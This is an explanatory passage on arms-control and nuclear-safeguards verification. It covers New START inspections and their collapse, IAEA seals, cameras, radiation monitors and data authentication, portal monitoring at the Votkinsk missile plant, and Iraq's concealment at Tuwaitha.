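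The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors was coming, without saying where it would go. After the team landed, Russian officials examined its equipment and could impound anything they thought had another use. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the type of inspection and the site. The Russians then had an hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and up to 24 hours to bring the team there.

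Both sides had already exchanged scale diagrams of their sites, and inspectors had to stay within the marked boundaries. Roads between separate parts of a base lay outside the inspection site, so inspectors could not check a container on one of these roads until it reached a part of the base they were inspecting. Before either side could redraw a boundary to exclude a building it no longer used for weapons, it had to say how it would make the building too small to hold a missile, or the entrance too narrow for one, and agree with the other side on an inspection.

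When the team arrived, an escort told the inspectors how many missiles were deployed at the base and how many warheads each carried. The team leader chose a missile to inspect only after hearing these figures, so the Russians could not correct the figure for the chosen missile, and a single check could expose a false figure for any missile at the base. If Russia had understated the warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random choices in a year would have had about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of those missiles.

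If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors first confirmed that it was the right silo. They used a satellite receiver that the Russians had provided and the team had tested and sealed at the airport. The reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres). A matching reading might also fit a neighbouring silo, but the rules required inspectors to accept it.

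The base's crew then exposed the front of the missile. They could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If an escort declared that another object in the front section was non-nuclear, the host could prove it with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons on its own. Inspectors tested the detector at the airport by taking two readings of background radiation, which could differ by no more than 30 per cent of their average. If the host wanted to use its own model of detector, the visiting side could examine one in advance and partly dismantle the sets meant for inspections.

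Inspectors took the host's word that an object was a warhead, and nobody measured it to confirm. This was a smaller weakness than it may seem, because a country that passed off a decoy as a warhead would only have used up part of its own limit. Countries instead had an incentive to pass off a warhead as something harmless, which the neutron check addressed. A later part of the nuclear record concerns the much harder task of confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

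The inspectors also read the missile's unique identifier, a permanent code that each side had to put on all its long-range missiles and heavy bombers. They did the same for the non-deployed missiles at the site. Each side applied the codes with its own technology, so it could have forged them. But a forged code would have had to match years of declarations about where each missile was. If the same code had turned up at two bases, or a missile had carried a code missing from the database, the side responsible would have had to explain it.

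Inspectors could not take their own photographs. If something looked doubtful, the two sides agreed on an angle, an escort took the picture with the host's camera, and both sides signed the prints. The prints went into a report, along with any unresolved questions. The escort could add a complaint about the inspectors' conduct, and the team leader could add a reply. The team could then fly home or go straight to another site for a second inspection. If the two governments still could not settle a question, they took it to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

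### Why New START was lighter and also deeper

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), New START's monitoring was less costly and complex than START I's, and its rules for converting or eliminating weapons were far less demanding. However, inspectors learned more about warheads than they had before.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Main inspection quotas, per side per year | 28 | 18 |
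| Notice before the team lands | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Warheads counted on a missile | The number assigned to its type | The number actually on it |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile long-range missiles only | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
| Telemetry | Recordings of nearly all test flights | Recordings of up to five flights a year |

The new way of counting warheads explains much of the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that START I inspectors only confirmed that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type. If that number was ten and they saw six, they had no reason to object. Under New START, the owner had to declare six, and inspectors checked that the missile carried exactly six. Each side therefore revealed how many warheads individual missiles carried, which is more sensitive than the capacity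 of a missile type.

The same change made telemetry less important. Analysts could now count warheads without working out what a missile could carry, although telemetry would still have helped them judge how many warheads a country might add later.

The smaller quota is also partly misleading. Under START I, checking a base's figures and counting the warheads on a missile were separate inspections with separate quotas, but a New START team did both on one visit. Russia also had fewer bases to inspect by then. The United States gave up more when it accepted the end of permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, because more visits to bases could not fully replace it.

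New START's warhead count was much less exact for bombers. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry. Bombers don't normally carry weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would usually have found none to count.

### How New START ended

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspections had still not resumed when the two countries agreed on 3 February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. The US government declared Russia in violation in January 2023.

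On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped supplying the data the treaty required but said it would respect the numerical limits, and the United States then withheld most of its data. From then on, each government had to judge the other's compliance mainly from satellites and other intelligence, which could not replace the warhead counts made during inspections.

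New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein described reports of a handshake agreement to stay within the limits for six months, with no verification or agreed definitions. Lewis argued that without definitions, each government could decide what counted as a deployed weapon. He expected US submarines to go to sea with more warheads, and thought the Navy could fairly easily reopen the four missile tubes it had disabled on each submarine under the treaty. If he is right, the less demanding conversion rules saved money while the treaty lasted but made the reductions easier to reverse.

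Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant gave a different account of Washington's position. According to its article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to extend the limits, but Washington refused to hold talks under the current conditions. If there was a handshake agreement, it had not led to anything that either side could inspect.

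The US, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in their Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026 but set no date for it, The Korea Times reported. The declaration contained no limits or monitoring, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. China has long rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, and it has never taken part in inspections of this kind. Even if it accepted reductions, the three governments would have to agree on what to declare before anyone could check it.

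### What inspectors cannot find this way

An inspector who checks a list can show that an entry is false, but has no direct way to discover what the list omits. In 1990, after nearly two years of INF inspections, East Germany disclosed that it held SS-23 missiles, a Soviet type that the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The Soviet Union had not listed them, and said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. US inspectors had no right to search East German depots that were not on the list.

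Declarations make undeclared weapons riskier to keep. If a country has declared the location of every mobile missile it owns, a satellite photograph of one on a forest road where none should be is evidence of a violation. Without the declaration, the same photograph would be weak evidence. A hidden missile force would also need crews, vehicles and maintenance, each of which gives the other side another chance to notice it. A small centrifuge plant in an ordinary industrial building is much harder to notice.

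For this reason the IAEA does not draw its broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material, for every state it inspects. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it drew that conclusion for 75 states for 2024. For another 92 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use. The agency was still assessing whether 61 of these had anything undeclared, and the other 31 had no Additional Protocol in force.

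## Seals, cameras and remote sensors

An inspection establishes what a plant holds on the day of the visit. For most of the year, IAEA inspectors are away and depend on the seals, cameras and radiation detectors they have left at the plant. This equipment can provide evidence that someone took material or, far more often, that nobody touched it, but it cannot stop an operator from taking any.

If seals or cameras have covered a container without a gap since its contents were last measured, that measurement is still valid. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

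In 2023 the IAEA verified about 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission. Only the remote monitoring had grown since 2021, when the IAEA verified 27,900 seals, maintained 1,378 cameras and monitored 148 facilities remotely.

### Following one container

In the earlier example, a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. On the first visit, an inspector weighs one container and measures its radiation to confirm the operator's figure. The inspector runs a wire through the lid and secures the wire with a numbered seal. A camera on the wall photographs the room every few minutes. On the next visit, an inspector looks for cuts or fresh welds on the container, checks the seal and reviews the images. If everything is in order, nobody has to measure the plutonium again.

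Suppose instead that the seal's wire has snapped. A forklift may have caught it, or someone may have opened the container. If the camera images show that nobody went near the lid, they may be enough to establish that the container stayed closed. If the camera had also stopped working, the record has a gap, and inspectors have to measure the container again as if for the first time.

A device failure is more serious when the device covers more containers. A broken seal puts one container in doubt, but if inspectors had relied on the camera alone, a gap in its images would put all 200 in doubt, and they would have to go back to measuring a random sample of 88.

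Spent reactor fuel in dry storage is much harder to measure again, because the cask's thick walls block most of the radiation that an outside instrument would need. Inspectors therefore often use two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a camera and a seal without a battery. If each failed independently once in a hundred times, both would fail together once in ten thousand. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had recently approved such a dual system for a dry store in Brazil.

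Finland is building a deep underground repository for its spent fuel. Once the operator has filled in the tunnels, nobody will be able to measure the fuel again without digging it up, so the record made as the fuel goes underground will have to last. The IAEA is assessing whether it could image what lies below using muons, particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere and that can pass through a great deal of rock. So far it has tested the idea only in computer simulations.

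### How seals show that someone has opened them

The metal cap seal, which the IAEA has used since the 1960s, is a copper and brass device about the size of a coin. The inspector loops a stranded wire around the item to be sealed, brings the ends together in the base of the seal and snaps a cap on top. According to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), each seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the IAEA records before issuing it. To replace the seal without detection, someone would have to reproduce markings that are hidden while it is closed.

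At the next inspection, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, and takes the old seal to Vienna, where staff compare its markings with the record. As of 2016, the IAEA distributed and checked about 16,000 of these seals a year. The procedure is cheap, but the agency would not discover a forged seal until after the inspector had left the country.

A metal cap seal also does not record when someone opened it. If inspectors check it once a year, they may discover an opening almost twelve months later, which far exceeds the one-month detection goal for unirradiated plutonium. The seal therefore helps with timely detection only if inspectors check it often enough.

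The IAEA is gradually replacing the metal cap with an aluminium and polycarbonate seal that inspectors can check on the spot. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), an inspector takes three reference photographs of the seal, using a reader with a special lens and light. On a later visit, an inspector photographs the seal again with the reader and compares the new pictures with the originals. The seal has an etched pattern to make copying harder, and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance.

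In the COBRA seal, the loop is a cable containing many thin optical fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, it cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern that is hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph on the next visit. As of 2016, the IAEA used about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually together with metal caps.

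Electronic seals also use a loop of optical fibre, but a battery-powered unit sends a pulse of light through it at short intervals. If the pulse does not return, the unit records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. Inspectors can read this record remotely, which removes most of the delay. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed its newest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, at eight facilities in four states, and had finalised the design of a wireless version.

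The IAEA uses lasers to monitor some large casks. One system scans the weld that closes the cask and maps its surface in detail. The small irregularities in the weld identify it, and cutting it open and rewelding it would leave a different surface. Another system, the laser curtain, detects anything that enters a defined area around the casks, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had laser curtains at five facilities.

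A seal reveals entry but does not prevent it. An operator can cut the wire in seconds, and most seals deter this only because inspectors will find out. Security researchers outside the IAEA have also shown over several decades that a skilled attacker can defeat many kinds of seal, including some expensive ones, without leaving obvious traces. Careful inspection of a seal often matters as much as its design. These findings do not make seals useless, but they are a good reason not to rely on a seal alone. A government would also have to defeat the cameras and hope that inspectors did not pick that container for measurement.

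### Cameras

IAEA surveillance cameras take still pictures at fixed intervals of one second to ten minutes or more. Still pictures use less battery power than film and are easier to review. The right interval depends on how quickly someone could move the material. If a crane takes 40 minutes to lift a cask and carry it out of a storage hall, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will record the move about four times. If a person carries a small container across the room in two minutes, the same camera has only a one in five chance of recording it. Enrichment plants therefore have shorter intervals than storage halls.

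The IAEA puts cameras in storage areas, in and near the ponds that hold spent fuel, and at every point through which nuclear material can pass. Some have fish-eye lenses that cover a whole room. The cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, and batteries can keep them running for long periods if the plant's power fails. A protected core inside the camera holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys that protect the camera's data. An electronic mechanism registers any attempt to get into the core.

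A camera can record that a crane lifted a cask, but not whether there was fuel in it. Inspectors need radiation detectors for that.

### Radiation monitors

Operators of most power reactors shut them down to refuel, which gives inspectors an opportunity to count the fuel. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have several fuel bundles replaced each day while they are running, so their fuel needs to be counted automatically. Neutron and gamma detectors track the bundles as machines load them, move them within the core and discharge them into the cooling pond. A typical CANDU reactor has around 20 sensors, according to Fournier.

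After about five years in the pond, the fuel is cool enough for dry storage, usually a few kilometres away. Operators load it into a transport cask, and the IAEA attaches a neutron detector whose battery can last up to eight weeks. If someone removed fuel on the way, the neutron reading would change. At the storage site, gamma detectors monitor the fuel as it enters the silo, and cameras film the transfer. Inspectors can then check that when radiation at the silo rises, the images from that time show a cask arriving.

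At research reactors, the IAEA can check for undeclared plutonium production by measuring heat. The more heat a reactor produces, the more nuclei it is splitting and the more neutrons it has for making plutonium. Sensors in the cooling circuit measure the flow of water and its temperature:

power = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 100 kilograms of water pass through a reactor each second and warm up by 24°C, the reactor is producing about 10 megawatts of heat. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes very roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. An operator who declared 10 megawatts but ran such a reactor at 20 megawatts for 300 days could produce about 3 extra kilograms of plutonium, but the doubled heat would be obvious in the data.

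### Measuring enrichment in the pipe

Inspectors at an enrichment plant used to depend mainly on gas samples sent to a laboratory. In 2015 the IAEA developed an online enrichment monitor, which measures uranium gas as it flows through a pipe from the centrifuges. The agency first used it at Natanz in Iran in January 2016.

A crystal beside the pipe detects gamma rays from uranium-235. The gamma count alone does not give the enrichment, because it also rises when there is more gas in the pipe. The monitor therefore measures pressure and temperature as well. In a fixed volume, the amount of gas is proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature, so

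enrichment ∝ gamma count × temperature ÷ pressure

Suppose the monitor shows 4 per cent enrichment. If the operator doubles the pressure, the gamma count also doubles, and the reading stays at 4 per cent. If the count rises fivefold while pressure and temperature stay the same, the enrichment has risen to 20 per cent. Uranium stuck to the pipe wall also emits gamma rays, which the IAEA has to allow for.

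The monitor's parts are in sealed boxes connected by special tubing, with a paint that shows any attempt to tamper with them. The monitor can store its results or send them to Vienna in real time, so inspectors need fewer samples. A newer system, which the United States has transferred to the IAEA, measures the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in the cylinders that enter and leave the plant.

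These instruments have not fully solved the problem. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists real-time detection of highly enriched uranium at plants declared to produce only low-enriched uranium among the capabilities for which the agency wants outside support. A monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe, so inspectors also need evidence that no gas takes another route.

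### Trusting data from the other side's building

The inspected state or its industry controls the buildings that house all this equipment, and the operator's staff are alone with it for most of the year. Inspectors therefore need data authentication, a way to confirm that the data came from their instrument and that nobody has altered them.

The standard way to detect changes to camera images is a digital signature. The camera calculates a short code from each image and a secret key, and stores the code with the image. If someone changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches. If the signed data also include the time and a running number, removing an image or swapping two of them leaves a visible error.

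Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data. The IAEA's cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection covering both authenticity and confidentiality. A host government does not want others to see images of its plant, but it may also want to read whatever leaves the building, to check that an instrument records only what the two sides agreed. Signing the data without encrypting them would let the host read them but not alter them without being detected.

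Authentication only covers data from the sensor onward, so a valid signature proves that the camera recorded an image, but not that the scene in front of the lens was genuine. Inspectors still have to visit, examine the equipment and its surroundings, and compare the data with other evidence.

Sharing equipment makes authentication more complicated. National and regional authorities run their own checks on nuclear plants, so the IAEA has authorised some equipment for shared use to avoid wasteful duplication. State authorities have supplied cameras and hardware for joint use and developed software to review the data. Operators can also open and close some electronic seals without an inspector present. Each seal records when it is opened, and inspectors later compare those times with the operator's declared work.

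The simplest kind of signature uses the same key to create and check a code, so anyone who can check the data can also forge them. The name of the IAEA's newest electronic seal refers to asymmetric cryptography, which uses two keys. The private key stays inside the device and creates the signature. The public key can only check it, so the IAEA can give it to the operator without making forgery possible. This does not help if whoever supplied or repaired the device altered it first, so the agency has to be able to examine shared equipment itself.

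### What leaves the site, and when

Equipment can store its data until an inspector collects it, or send it to the IAEA's headquarters or a regional office. Remote transmission saves inspectors the trip and lets the IAEA spot failing equipment early, before a weak battery causes months of missing images.

A state that does not want images of a sensitive plant to leave the country could still agree to send state-of-health data, which show whether the camera has power, whether it is recording and whether its housing is closed. The images stay on site, so the IAEA knows that a record exists but not what is in it. This can prevent long gaps in the record, but it does little for timely detection, because inspectors learn about a suspicious movement only when they next visit. If the images were transmitted too, inspectors could learn about it the same day, provided that someone looked at them.

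The IAEA credits its remote data collection, cameras and unattended monitors with maintaining continuity of knowledge at Ukrainian facilities where the war has affected inspectors' access. Three Ukrainian nuclear plants have resumed sending spent fuel to a central store at Chornobyl after an interruption that began in 2022. The IAEA monitors the store with unattended equipment that transmits its data.

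### Sensing from outside the country

Some evidence can be collected without any equipment at the site. The International Monitoring System, the test-ban treaty's network of stations, can detect a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, and analysts work out where it happened by comparing when the waves reach different stations. They can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of waves, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other. They cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size by the waves alone, so they also look for radioactive xenon, a gas that forms when nuclei split and that can seep out through cracks in the rock. A well-sealed test may release too little xenon to detect. North Korea expelled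 IAEA inspectors in 2009, and according to Georgia Tech, a US university, outsiders now have to rely on satellite images, seismic data and airborne traces such as xenon. Analysts can use such evidence to establish that North Korea has tested a bomb, but they cannot use seismic data to count the containers of plutonium in a store.

### How the record breaks

Equipment failure is rare. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and measurement and monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025. It bases this figure on the number of failures divided by the number of times it used a system. It attributes the high availability to spare components and preventive maintenance. But the figure is an average, and a single failure can have serious consequences if it affects the only camera in a full store.

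Inspectors have to judge each gap in surveillance by what someone could have done during it. A power cut that stops a camera for 20 minutes matters little in a hall where moving a cask takes an hour, but it is long enough for someone to remove several small containers of plutonium from a room. Since a deliberate power cut looks much like an accidental one, inspectors usually do better to measure the material again than to argue about the cause.

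Interference can also be subtle. The IAEA's 2026 list of needs includes the ability to detect and deal rapidly with breaches of unattended systems, and to evaluate new vulnerabilities as technology advances. One of its examples is checking the conduits that protect the cables. A government that is willing to be caught can interfere openly. Iran kept inspectors from seeing recordings after February 2021 and later had cameras taken down, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. Cryptography can't prevent this, but other governments at least learn from the removal that something has changed.

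In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment on its register, which together had cost more than 259 million euros. The department expects replacement costs from the late 2020s to exceed what member states have contributed in the past.

Even a perfect record is useless until someone reviews it. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 52,600 a year, and one that takes a picture every second produces 31.5 million. If all 1,376 cameras in use in 2023 had run at the slower rate, they would have taken about 72 million pictures that year, nearly all of them showing nothing of interest.

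For years, inspectors have used software that picks out images containing movement. This removes pictures of an empty room but keeps those of every worker who walks past. The IAEA has now developed deep-learning software, trained on surveillance images, which it has authorised for use at seven facilities in Canada and validated for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review. However, the software could miss an important image. If it passed on 1 per cent of a camera's 52,600 pictures, an inspector would have only 526 to review, but might never see a picture of a cask leaving the building.

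## Permanent monitoring at factory gates

Seals and cameras cover the time when inspectors are away. The United States and the Soviet Union instead each kept inspectors day and night at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, an arrangement called portal monitoring. The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 people there for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, an American team started work at the assembly plant in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. A Soviet team arrived the same day at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. Both teams could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter, but not go inside.

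### Why the exit mattered

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. According to the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long. To tell the missiles apart, inspectors had to detect either the third stage or the 20-centimetre difference in the length of the second stage while the missile was inside a closed canister.

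Satellites could not do this, and American inspectors could not easily do it after a missile had left the factory. At missile bases, the treaty let them examine the canister of a permitted missile only from the outside, with measuring tools and radiation detectors. The SS-25 was also mobile, so they might not have found a particular missile again. At the factory gate, they could check each new missile before it was deployed, and the treaty gave them some rights to look inside the canister.

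The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union did not have this problem in Utah. The negotiators chose the Hercules plant in Magna for reciprocity. It had stopped making Pershing motors in 1987 but still made other rocket motors. Under the treaty, both sides would lose their monitoring rights if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that looked like a banned one.

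### How a missile left Votkinsk

The treaty's inspection protocol allowed large loads to leave through only one gate, the portal. The site could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside only in an emergency. The Americans patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter on foot to check that nobody had made another way out.

If a load was big and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage, the Soviet side had to declare before it reached the portal whether it contained a missile or stage of at least that size. A shorter stage could leave unchecked, but it was of little use without the rest of the missile. The vehicle and the declaration determined what inspectors could do next.

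| Vehicle at the portal | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light for a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| Large and heavy enough, but declared not to contain such a missile or stage | Check the inside; the host had to prove that any large container held nothing banned |
| Declared to contain such a missile or stage | Weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents; open up to eight canisters a year |

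When inspectors chose to open a canister, the missile stayed inside while they measured its stages. Every month, the team leader gave the hosts a report listing how many missiles had left and any measurements taken inside canisters. The hosts could add comments, and each side kept a copy.

The openings were a good deterrent to large-scale cheating but would probably miss a single SS-20. Suppose the plant shipped 50 missiles a year and inspectors opened eight at random. If ten of the 50 were SS-20s, the inspectors would have about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. With five, the chance would fall to 60 per cent, and with one, to 16 per cent. An imaging machine could check every missile, so the Americans considered it essential.

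At Magna, Soviet inspectors first used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether any cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the gates each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, but most could not have held anything that large.

### The dispute over CargoScan

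In the treaty talks, Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed letting the Americans use imaging devices at Votkinsk. The American machine, CargoScan, was an X-ray system large enough to scan a railcar as a cable pulled it through. Soviet engineers had to put up its building, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. CargoScan was still not running after the first year of monitoring. Opponents of the treaty in Washington used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify such agreements, according to inspector Justin Lifflander's *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015).

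The two governments signed detailed rules for the equipment in December 1989. The Americans installed the X-ray unit in January 1990 and soon declared the system ready, but Soviet officials disagreed, questioning the storage of data on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation and the safety of the X-rays. Lifflander recalled that they worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what the images would reveal about its design. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they wanted the machine to show no more of the missile than was needed to establish its dimensions. The demand was reasonable because the SS-25 was one of their most modern missiles and a few lengths and diameters were enough to identify it.

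On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound and guard it together while their governments talked. The Defence Ministry was set to fine the factory for late delivery. Factory officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help pay.

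On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the railcar would leave without a scan. The American site commander declared that this violated his government's rights and asked the officials to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and counted three stages, as they would expect in an SS-25. Two more railcars left later that day after a manual inspection but no scan. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The US government was already dissatisfied with the Soviet explanation for the SS-23 missiles in East Germany, which had become public the week before.

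The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk for five days. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the December rules allowed. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles.

The right to open canisters gave the inspectors another way to identify the first missile, which made it easier for Washington to negotiate over the refusal. Lifflander says the Americans classed it as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. Both governments also had reason to avoid a crisis, because they expected to sign separate treaties on long-range nuclear arms and conventional forces that year. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes from this and other US-Soviet disputes that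 success often depends more on politics than on technique. Technical fixes work best when both sides want to avoid a political dispute, as they did in 1990. The X-ray dispute could have ended monitoring if either government had wanted a reason to end it.

### Counting permitted missiles under START I

START I gave the Americans at Votkinsk a second monitoring task, which began in January 1995, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's 2007 fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Monitoring under the treaty also began at Pavlograd in Ukraine, which had assembled another long-range missile, the SS-24, but the two governments ended it there after about five months.

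Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had looked for banned missiles among permitted ones, whereas under START I they counted the permitted ones. Mobile missiles are designed to be hard to find, and Lewis (2009), in *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, explains that watching production gives some confidence that the other side is not secretly stockpiling them. The Americans could compare their count at the gate with the numbers and locations Russia declared.

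Monitors made this count without X-rays, which START I did not allow. Under the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an escort declared any large object at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal. Monitors then measured and visually inspected the canister and recorded the code on each missile. The treaty's equipment list, in the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, included sensors to detect a breach in the fence.

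Russia had a matching right at a plant in Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol had assembled the Peacekeeper missile. That right ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making Peacekeepers. The INF Treaty's inspection rights at Votkinsk and Magna ended the following month. Russia then had no monitors at American factories, while American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I.

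### Why the Americans left

The last US monitors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired. There were 20 of them, according to AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009).

Moscow objected mainly because the monitoring was one-sided. *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (RIA Novosti, 2009) cited a source close to the talks, who said that Russia had not monitored any American plants since 2001 and that many other measures were available. *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* (The Moscow Times) reported that Moscow wanted no foreign monitors on Russian territory under the next treaty. Russia was still building new missiles, so it had more to reveal at the factory gate than the United States did.

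Critics in Washington thought the loss was serious. The Washington Times (2009) quoted a senior Republican Senate aide who warned that Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles, and another who said that nobody could count mobile missiles from space. The head of Russia's missile forces had said that Russia would start assembling a new type, the RS-24, once START I expired. An American official replied that Washington already had "a pretty good idea" of where Russia's missile programme was heading. Brookings' *The End of START* called counting mobile missiles without Votkinsk "probably a soluble problem" and suggested that access to telemetry mattered more to Washington.

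Accounts differ on whether the United States tried to keep monitoring Votkinsk. The Washington Times reported that the Obama administration had decided not to ask, and that it blamed an agreement inherited from the Bush administration. Paula DeSutter, the Bush official responsible, denied that any such agreement existed. She said her November 2008 proposal had left out Votkinsk because the Bush team did not intend to limit missiles. But RIA Novosti reported that Washington insisted on continued monitoring, and AFP cited reports that Moscow had refused a request to extend it. On 20 October, officials from both countries signed procedures for closing the site under the old treaty, but those procedures do not show what the United States sought in the new one.

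According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, New START instead required each side to give notice within 48 hours of a treaty-limited item leaving a production facility. The Americans could still check codes and missile numbers at bases, but they no longer counted production themselves. A hidden force of hundreds of missiles would have been hard to run unnoticed, so the more realistic danger was a smaller number of undeclared missiles kept in storage.

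### Cost, friction and spying

Permanent monitoring required a large staff. Thirty people living at one plant all year amount to nearly 11,000 person-days, more than three-quarters of the time that IAEA inspectors spend in the field worldwide in a year. The comparison is rough, because the 30 at Votkinsk included cooks, engineers and medical staff, but permanent monitoring clearly took far more staff time per site. Up to 23 of the Americans worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. In January 1989, the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of cargo for the compound. The host built the housing, and the inspecting side paid for it.

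Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in 1991, described 30 people confined to about 2.5 acres. They had to request permission to leave 24 hours in advance, often did not get it, and always had escorts outside. Everyone, including Sanders, worked 12-hour shifts watching traffic. Still, relations were often friendly. The Americans held open days, Soviet inspectors gave talks to clubs in Utah, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages that began at Votkinsk.

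Friendships between inspectors and hosts were also an obvious concern for counterintelligence officers. The American Conservative notes that the Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared that inspectors would be spies. The treaty limited what inspectors could learn by keeping them out of the plants, requiring escorts for travel, and letting the host examine their equipment and reject proposed monitors. The Americans worried about spying at Magna too, because the wider Hercules works made motors for other nuclear missiles, including the Trident. They trained employees in security precautions before the Soviet team arrived. Most of the available recollections come from people who ran the system, so they are better evidence that the two sides could work together than that nobody spied.

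### Where gate monitoring can work

Portal monitoring suited Votkinsk because Russia eventually assembled all its intercontinental missiles there. One team could therefore monitor the production that mattered most, but each additional factory would have needed its own team. The method also could not detect a secret factory or missiles stockpiled before monitoring began.

The product's size mattered just as much. A missile in its canister takes up a railcar and needs a wide gate, so inspectors could ignore most other traffic. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, would fit in a lunchbox. Centrifuges and AI chips are also smaller than missiles, so inspectors monitoring centrifuge production in Iran or the gates of a data centre might have to search every vehicle and every person.

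Reciprocity helped both governments accept the intrusion, even though the Soviet team at Magna was watching for a product the plant no longer made. But the treaties tied monitoring rights to continued production, so monitoring became one-sided once the United States stopped making missiles.

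## Access to undeclared and sensitive sites

American inspectors at Votkinsk knew where Russia assembled its missiles and only had to watch the gate, but a government that wants to build a bomb in secret will do the work at a site it has not declared. Until 1991 the IAEA, which planned its inspections plant by plant, made little effort to find such sites.

### How Iraq hid a programme beside inspected reactors

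Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the research reactors' fuel and found none missing. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium. These buildings were not among the agreed strategic points, so inspectors never entered them.

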